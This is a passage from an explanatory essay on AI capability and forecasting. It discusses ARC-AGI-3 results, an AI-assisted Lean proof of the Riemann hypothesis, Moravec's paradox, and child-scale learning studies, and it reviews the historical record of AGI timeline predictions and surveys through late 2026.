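ARC-AGI-3 shows an even faster change. The ARC Prize Foundation released this test, a set of simple turn-based games without instructions, in March 2026. A player has to find out what the controls do, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games. In May, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ddxgz's *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*.

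By early September, OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 62.7% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes down. With a setup that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. Much of its apparent inability to learn the games therefore came from losing its earlier reasoning.

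In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). That run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

The foundation had expected people to keep one advantage, because a program that finished a game might still need far more moves to work out the rules. But with its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. The comparison was with about 500 members of the public, not specifically with children. It does show that a program can now learn some new things from very little experience, provided it has already learned an enormous amount from other sources.

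ARC Prize does not consider the result to be proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is much messier. A child who wants a biscuit from a high shelf knows the goal, but nobody has limited what she can do to get the biscuit.

While playing, GPT-6 Astra invented a shorthand for the state of the game and the moves it planned, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this vindicating, because he had argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. He has a point about the usefulness of symbols, but the shorthand is poor support for the view that people have to build them in. A trained network produced it without anyone programming it in, much as McClelland had expected in 2009.

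### Moravec's paradox after the Riemann hypothesis

Also in 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it sets a strict limit on how far the number of primes below a given point can stray from a standard estimate. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and it passed independent checks the next day. Williams doubts that people have written that much Lean in total (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

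Moravec's paradox is the observation that adult reasoning is easier for computers than a small child's perception and movement. A machine that helps to settle the most famous problem in mathematics but gets lost in a child's maze would illustrate it. Wang and colleagues say that their results validate the paradox for vision, and it did fairly describe the models of January 2026. The best evidence comes from Tan and colleagues, who found that the same models that did well on school mathematics could hardly tell a rotated shape from its reflection.

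By November the contrast was much weaker. Models using Python had come close to adults on BabyVision months before the Riemann proof, so no single model is known to have both produced that proof and scored as low as the January models. The mental rotation result may also be out of date, since OpenAI had released several models after GPT 5.3. It is still true that machines became very good at mathematics before they could reliably follow a line across a page. But the evidence from still pictures no longer supports the stronger claim that a small child's perception is close to impossible for a computer.

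The speed of the change also fits Narayanan's view that the paradox partly reflects what researchers choose to work on. Before 2026, few developers had much reason to care whether a model could count hidden blocks. Once a public test existed, companies began to report their scores on it alongside their mathematics results. This doesn't prove that the test caused the improvement, and some models may have been trained on its published puzzles.

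A program can answer every question in all three tests without a body, and Wang and colleagues deliberately left movement out. The tests therefore provide no evidence about the half of the paradox that concerns movement, and a robot whose software scores well on BabyVision could still be very bad at putting on a sock.

### Knowledge from text and reasoning without a body

The models in these comparisons have the large amount of everyday knowledge that Lenat thought a program would need. They learned it mainly from text, whereas Cyc's staff had to type it in. Their knowledge of words, stories and numbers lets them compete with schoolchildren, and no program without such broad knowledge has done so.

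The five-legged cat shows a limit to this success. A model trained on text about millions of four-legged cats is likely to predict four legs, and it needs accurate vision to detect an exception. More text about cats would only strengthen that prediction. AI systems lacked knowledge in 2007, but adding it did not automatically give them a child's ability to see what is in front of them.

The argument that intelligence needs a body has lost more ground. In its strong form, it implies that programs without senses and limbs should have stalled on everyday matters and certainly on learning unfamiliar games, but they did not. Their remaining weaknesses in early 2026 were more encouraging for its supporters, because they included rotation and hidden blocks, which a child has plenty of chances to learn about by turning toys over and building towers.

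Two facts count against that reading. Tan and colleagues cite work in which specialised vision networks solve mental rotation problems, although these networks cannot handle objects. Scores on BabyVision also rose by 40 points without the models being given bodies. Acting on the world may still be a very efficient way to learn these things, even if it is not the only way.

### Learning from a child's share of experience

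All of these models learned from far more words than any child hears. A child hears at most about 100 million words by the age of 12 or 13, while GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion, about 3,000 times as many. Tan and colleagues point out that language models get much less of every other kind of data than children do. Children see, touch and move for years before they learn to read.

Some researchers have therefore tried to train networks on what a child experiences. Their main source is SAYCam, a collection of video from cameras that babies wore on their heads. It contains 472 hours, according to Li (2025), or about 2% of a child's waking time in her first five years.

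In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University published an experiment with 61 hours of this video, about five days of waking life, all from one child between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They paired still frames with 37,500 things people said to the child, and trained a network to produce similar lists of numbers for a frame and the words spoken at that moment, and different lists for mismatched pairs. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures, the network chose the right picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, a network that learned from 400 million captioned images on the web, scored 67%.

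This is a striking result for so little data, and it shows that a network can begin to connect words with things without a special mechanism for learning words. But the test covered only 22 categories, and a two-year-old does much more with words than match them to pictures. The network also relied indirectly on a body, because the child wearing the camera decided what to approach and look at.

Newer work concentrates on prediction. A "world model" is a program that predicts how a scene will change, and using one "zero-shot" means applying it to a task without training it on examples of that task. In *Zero-shot world models are developmentally efficient learners* (2026), Aw, Kotar and colleagues argue that such programs can learn efficiently by the standards of child development. Tan and colleagues cite the paper when they suggest that better models of children will need better vision. Tan's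 team could not compare the 1,547 children with a model trained on children's own experience, because they had no access to one that could take their tests.

In the BabyLM competition, which began in 2023, entrants train a network on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter version, and the organisers test it on grammar and understanding. The winning design in the first year outperformed models trained on trillions of words. Many entrants had tried to imitate an upbringing by training on simple sentences before harder ones, but this mostly did not help. That result counts against Turing's hope that much of a machine's ability could come from a good education, although sorting sentences by difficulty is a very limited form of education.

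In the second year, 2024, entrants could also train on pictures with text, but no entry in that category beat the organisers' own baseline models. Although everybody had the same limit on words, networks that used more computation generally did better. A learner can apparently make up for some missing data by doing more computation on the data it has.

BabyLM's tests cover only a small part of what a child can do. A network that judges grammar well after training on 100 million words still can't hold a sensible conversation about a broken toy. None of these experiments has produced a child's general abilities from only as much experience as a child gets, and the successes of the largest models do not show that anyone knows how to do this.

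The British National Corpus, a collection of English texts and conversations finished in 1994, contains 100 million words. Anyone who knew how to learn language as efficiently as a child does would have had enough words by then, though not the sights and sounds that go with them. AI in 2007 therefore had too little text only for methods that need thousands of times more.

Limited computing power would still have made training slow. A transformer with 100 million weights needs about 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for one training pass through 100 million words. A good 2007 desktop running at a quarter of its full speed would have taken eight weeks for one pass and a year and a half for ten. A laboratory with 20 such machines could have completed the ten passes in a month if the work had been shared efficiently, but the transformer had not yet been invented.

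## The record of forecasts and what it says about forecasting AI

To predict when human-level AI will arrive, a forecaster has to decide what the field lacks. A forecaster who thinks it lacks only computing power can estimate the year by extending a hardware trend, but there is no such trend for missing ideas. The early forecasts set dates that passed without human-level AI. Many of the people who gave dates after 2007 seem to have made the opposite mistake of predicting it too late.

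### The dates

Some famous forecasts circulate in a shortened or garbled form. Muehlhauser (2016) consulted the original texts of many of them for the foundation Open Philanthropy.

| Year | Forecaster | Forecast | Date given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Turing | After five minutes of questions, an average person fails to spot the computer at least 30% of the time | About 2000 | Missed; language models did it in the 2020s |
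| 1957 | Simon and Newell | A computer is the world chess champion | 1967 | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | 1967 | Missed by decades |
| 1959 | I. J. Good | "A really useful artificial brain" | 1972 to 1989 | Missed |
| 1960 | Simon | Machines can do "any work that a man can do" | 1980 | Missed |
| 1961 | Claude Shannon | Something close to the robots of science fiction | 1971 to 1976 | Missed |
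| 1962 | Good | A machine with a baby's intelligence, and soon far more | 1978 | Missed |
| 1967 | Minsky | The problem of AI is "substantially solved" | Within a generation | Missed |
| 1998 | Moravec | Cheap computers match the brain's power | 2020s | About right, by his estimate of the brain |
| 1999 onwards | Kurzweil | A computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Open, for his stricter version of the test |
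| 2007 | Norvig, half joking | Human-level intelligence | 2030 | Open |
| 2008 | Shane Legg, later a founder of DeepMind | AI passes human level | Mid-2020s | Close, but not clearly met |

Simon and Newell also predicted in their 1957 speech that within ten years computers would write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would take the form of programs or statements about them (*1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, Conversable Economist, 2020). In a 1998 email exchange with Rapaport, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, Simon called the speech's four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. That assessment is hard to accept, because the chess prediction took four times as long to come true as he had said.

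Simon's line about "any work that a man can do" is less extreme in context. He expected people to keep an advantage in face-to-face services and in jobs that require flexibility in rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant a machine with general human ability. Accounts of the deadline differ, and American Heritage (2001) gives it as 1985.

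Good, a British mathematician, came closest to forecasting a childlike intelligence. In 1962 he wrote that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a baby's intelligence would then cost many times more, and a Newton's only slightly more than a baby's. He guessed a date of 1978 and a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. By 1970 he expected a machine cleverer than any person in about 1994, 16 years later than his first date.

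Minsky may never have made his most famous forecast, that a machine would have average human intelligence in three to eight years. *Life* magazine attributed it to him in 1970, but he denied saying it, and another researcher interviewed for the article said that many of its quotations were imaginary or out of context. The article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". Minsky later said he had agreed with McCarthy that AI would take between four and 400 years, though Muehlhauser found no record of him taking that view before 1981.

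Ordinary researchers were more cautious than famous ones. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists on when computers would show intelligence "at adult human level". According to Muehlhauser, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. The largest group did not expect intelligence at that level before 2022.

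For the next two decades hardly anyone published a date. The collection Muehlhauser examined has only three forecasts made between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz, all based on computing power. The excitement of the 1980s was mostly about selling expert systems.

In 2006 Dartmouth College held a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of McCarthy's workshop. The audience voted on when computers would be able to "simulate every aspect of human intelligence". AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* reports that 41% chose "more than 50 years" and 41% chose "never". Nobody seems to know how many people voted. Many were probably students, and some may have taken "every aspect" to include consciousness. McCarthy told the meeting that human-level AI by 2056 was likely but not assured.

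Norvig joked the following year that it was 23 years away. Goertzel, who retold the joke from memory, wondered whether such a distant date was a way of saying "Somebody else's problem!"

### Is AI always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested this suspicion. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a small organisation concerned with the future of AI, had searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a timeline. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year by a few rules:

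- For a range, he took the midpoint.
- If a forecaster named a year with a 50% chance, he took that year.
- For a group of experts, he took the median answer.
- If a forecaster gave a date only for AI somewhat below or above human level, he used it unchanged.

These rules can lose much of what a forecaster meant. McCarthy told a reporter in 1977 that AI would take "five to 500 years". The rules would turn this into a forecast of 2229, although his point was that nobody could know.

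The predicted dates varied widely, and forecasters often differed by fifty years. Of 62 predictions labelled as expert, 21 (34%) placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. The theory failed because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

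They concluded that experts did no better than anyone else, and repeated this in Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. But they had misread their own spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that it had no column for expertise. The 62 "expert" entries were those marked "expert authority", a label for how somebody had arrived at a prediction. Kurzweil, Moravec and Brooks each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by what the forecasters did:

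| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The habit of predicting AI in about twenty years was therefore strongest among people who had built their careers on general intelligence or on writing about the future. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version with 65 predictions, gives a median date of 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers in predictions made since 2000. These groups have only 13 and 16 members. The gap may also reflect who chooses to work on AGI, since someone who expects it in a century has less reason to start.

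People who volunteer forecasts are unusual too. When surveyed, similar groups gave dates roughly a decade later than those in public statements, perhaps because people with striking views are more eager to publish them. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in the cleaned collection came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012.

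A more basic limit is that human-level AI did not exist in 2012, so the only forecasts of it that could be settled by then were the ones that had failed. The 15 failures are therefore weak evidence about the 80 predictions that were still open. A new forecast can also resemble the failed ones and still be right. A forecast of twenty years was wrong in 1965, but the same forecast made in 2007 gives 2027, a year that several well-informed forecasters now take seriously.

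### Why the early dates were too early

Early forecasters, at least those who published, really were optimistic. All six predictions from before 1980 in the cleaned dataset put AI closer than the overall median of 30 years. If each were equally likely to fall above or below the median, all six would fall below it only (1/2)⁶ = 1.6% of the time.

Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, blames four fallacies:

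1. **Narrow success is a step towards general intelligence.** Michie listed seven abilities that a basic intelligent system would need, such as making plans and recovering from mistakes. He found each in one experimental program or another and concluded that complete systems, "at the most primitive level", were not very far off.
2. **What is easy for people is easy for machines.** This is the mistake behind Moravec's paradox. Michie avoided it, and wrote that going to the tobacconist and back was a much harder mission for a computer than going to the Moon.
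3. **A program does what its name suggests.** A researcher who calls a piece of code "UNDERSTAND" may come to believe that it understands. The General Problem Solver had a similarly hopeful name.
4. **Intelligence is all in the brain.** If so, a machine can do without a body.

The first three fallacies fit the early forecasts well. The fourth looks weaker now that programs without bodies have learned so much about everyday life. Mitchell also attributed the optimism of 2021 to all four, just before language models improved faster than most experts expected. These fallacies can make a forecaster overconfident, but one who avoids them all still has no way to work out a date.

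Armstrong and colleagues judge the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop less harshly. The organisers had a record of turning complicated problems into simple models that worked, and nobody had yet discovered that parsing English was harder than advanced arithmetic. Their credentials made them seem far more credible than Dreyfus, who had no background in computing but correctly predicted in 1965 that the optimism would fade.

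### Two lessons from the same failures

One natural lesson is that people who have been wrong for fifty years will keep being wrong. A commenter on Overcoming Bias argued in 2008 that past predictions had overshot so consistently that everyone should be "extremely skeptical" of a sudden jump. In the same discussion, Hanson defended Schank's pessimism, which Yudkowsky had dismissed, by arguing that Schank had far more experience trying to build AI than Yudkowsky did.

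Failure is evidence, but a simple calculation shows how much it can support. Suppose that a forecaster in 2006 knew only that people had tried to build AI for 50 years without success. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, gives the chance of at least one success in the next *m* years after *n* years of failure as

1 − (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1).

With *n* and *m* both 50, the rule gives a probability of success of 1 − 51/101, or about 50%. At most 18% of the Dartmouth audience expected success by 2056. Fifty years of failure alone did not justify that much pessimism, though the rule ignores everything else anyone knew about AI, and the question put to the audience set an unusually high bar for success.

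Later surveys were less gloomy but still put AI decades away. Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* reports a poll from 2012 and 2013 about machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median estimates for a 50% chance of such machines fell between 2040 and 2050. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* describes a poll about "superintelligence", an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. None of the 80 respondents expected it within 10 years, and 92.5% said it would take more than 25 years or never happen.

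Respondents to a larger survey in 2016 gave a median date of about 2061 for when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When asked instead about the automation of all human jobs, they put it 125 years away. Slate Star Codex suggested that the wording had affected the answers or that respondents had not understood the question. Respondents also put the automation of their own job, AI research, 80 years away.

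These long-range dates have not arrived, so nobody can score them yet, but the same researchers also forecast smaller things. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares their dates with what happened:

| Task | Forecast | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Write simple sorting programs in Python | 2026 | 2021 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2022 |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2022 |
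| Beat the best human players at *Angry Birds* | 2020 | Not when the article appeared |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021 | Not when the article appeared |

The researchers were too pessimistic about some tasks with language and code and too optimistic about laundry. Other evidence suggests that the direction of forecasting errors changed around 2022. An analysis of 64 forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus in July 2021 had found weak signs that people expected faster progress than occurred, according to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023). Then language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023, as Planned Obsolescence reports.

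Experts do not always predict progress too late, either. Mitchell recalls a 2016 headline forecast of ten million self-driving cars by 2020. Forecasters in those years were years too early about cars and years too late about computer code, so shifting all their forecasts in either direction would have made some of them worse.

### Hardware trends against expert judgement

Armstrong and colleagues expected forecasts from an explicit model to do better than unaided judgement, because other people can check the model's assumptions. They distinguished "grind", which needs only more work and money, from "insight", which needs a new idea. Making chips faster is mostly grind. They gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that needs insight, because they saw no good way to predict when somebody would prove it. Alpöge and Claude proved it twelve years later, in November 2026.

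The one real advantage of hardware forecasts is that the predicted date changes fairly little with the estimate of the brain's computing power. Estimates run from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, a factor of 10,000, or about 13 doublings. If computers double in speed every 18 months, that difference moves the date by only about 20 years, whereas McCarthy's range for the arrival of new ideas was 495 years wide.

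But the trend only predicts when the hardware will be available. By Moravec's estimate, the fastest supercomputer was already powerful enough for a mind in 2007, but none had appeared. His date for cheap machines has held up better. AI became broadly capable in the early 2020s, when a top graphics card could do nearly 10¹⁴ operations a second. Yet that card would have needed more than 30,000 years to do the 10²⁶ FLOP it takes to train a leading model. Moravec got the decade about right, but his estimate left out most of the computation, because he expected big computers to do the training and did not estimate how big they would have to be.

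The hardware forecasters' apparent success is weak evidence for their approach. Moravec and Kurzweil do not count as two independent successes, because they belonged to a small group who read one another's work. In a collection of 95 dated predictions spread over more than a century, someone will be close regardless of the outcome. In a poll described in GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, the American public gave a 44% chance of such intelligence by 2027, expecting it sooner than the experts did, but few people would conclude that the public had a better theory of AI.

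The same mistake is easy to make with careers. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews regrets having thought that several people he knew were making a bad bet by devoting their working lives to AI. They are now well known because the bet paid off. Lists of such people leave out those who made the same bet in 2007 on methods that went nowhere.

A fairer test is to ask whom a sensible person would have believed at the time. Muehlhauser applied this test to Dreyfus's 1965 critique, found it largely correct, and thought it would probably have persuaded him, though he could not be sure. Someone who trusted Dreyfus in 1965 would have been right, but would have been badly wrong to still trust him in 2007.

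### The forecasts of late 2026

*2022 AI expert survey results* reported a median forecast of 2059 for the year by which there is a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. A repeat of the survey in 2023, with 2,778 researchers, gave 2047. A twelve-year shift in one year suggests that the earlier forecasts had little basis.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, went much further in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). All its forecasters think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow its development substantially. Before this update, the highest chance any of them had given of such AI arriving before 2029 was 50%. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding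 up research at one laboratory.

Legg uses a less demanding standard, "minimal AGI", which he defines as an artificial agent that can do the kinds of mental task that people can typically do. He puts the chance of it before 2028 at about 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). His date has therefore slipped by only a few years since 2008, whereas Good's slipped by sixteen years over eight years. But Legg also went on to help found one of the companies building such systems, so he had a part in the progress he was forecasting.

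These forecasts depart from the old habit of predicting AI in about twenty years. Anyone can check a 2027 date while the forecasters are still working, so they could be embarrassed if they are wrong. This makes it more likely that they mean what they say, but Simon also set a deadline he would live to see, and his forecast was wrong.

### What forecasters can do better

Old long-range forecasts are often impossible to score, according to Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, because they are vague, give no level of confidence and have nothing to stand comparison with. The record supports some fairly simple remedies:

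- Name an event that a stranger could check. Everyone agrees on the day Deep Blue beat Kasparov, but the 2016 survey got answers many decades apart for two descriptions of almost the same thing.
- Give probabilities for several dates. The organisers of the 1972 poll apparently never asked how confident people were, so nobody can tell a firm "20 years" from a guess.
- Forecast the hardware separately from what people will manage to do with it. Moravec's supercomputer arrived on time and his robot minds did not.
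- Make some short-range forecasts as well, and revise the long ones when these turn out wrong. A researcher who had expected simple Python programs in 2026 had a good reason to reconsider in 2021.
- Let somebody else keep the score. Volunteers who checked Kurzweil's predictions from 1999 found them surprisingly good, Armstrong and colleagues report, but his own marking was very inaccurate.
- Publish the data. Grace could find the mistake about experts only because Armstrong and Sotala had put their spreadsheet online.
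- Read the original before laughing at it. People still quote Minsky's three to eight years from an article that got Turing's first name wrong.
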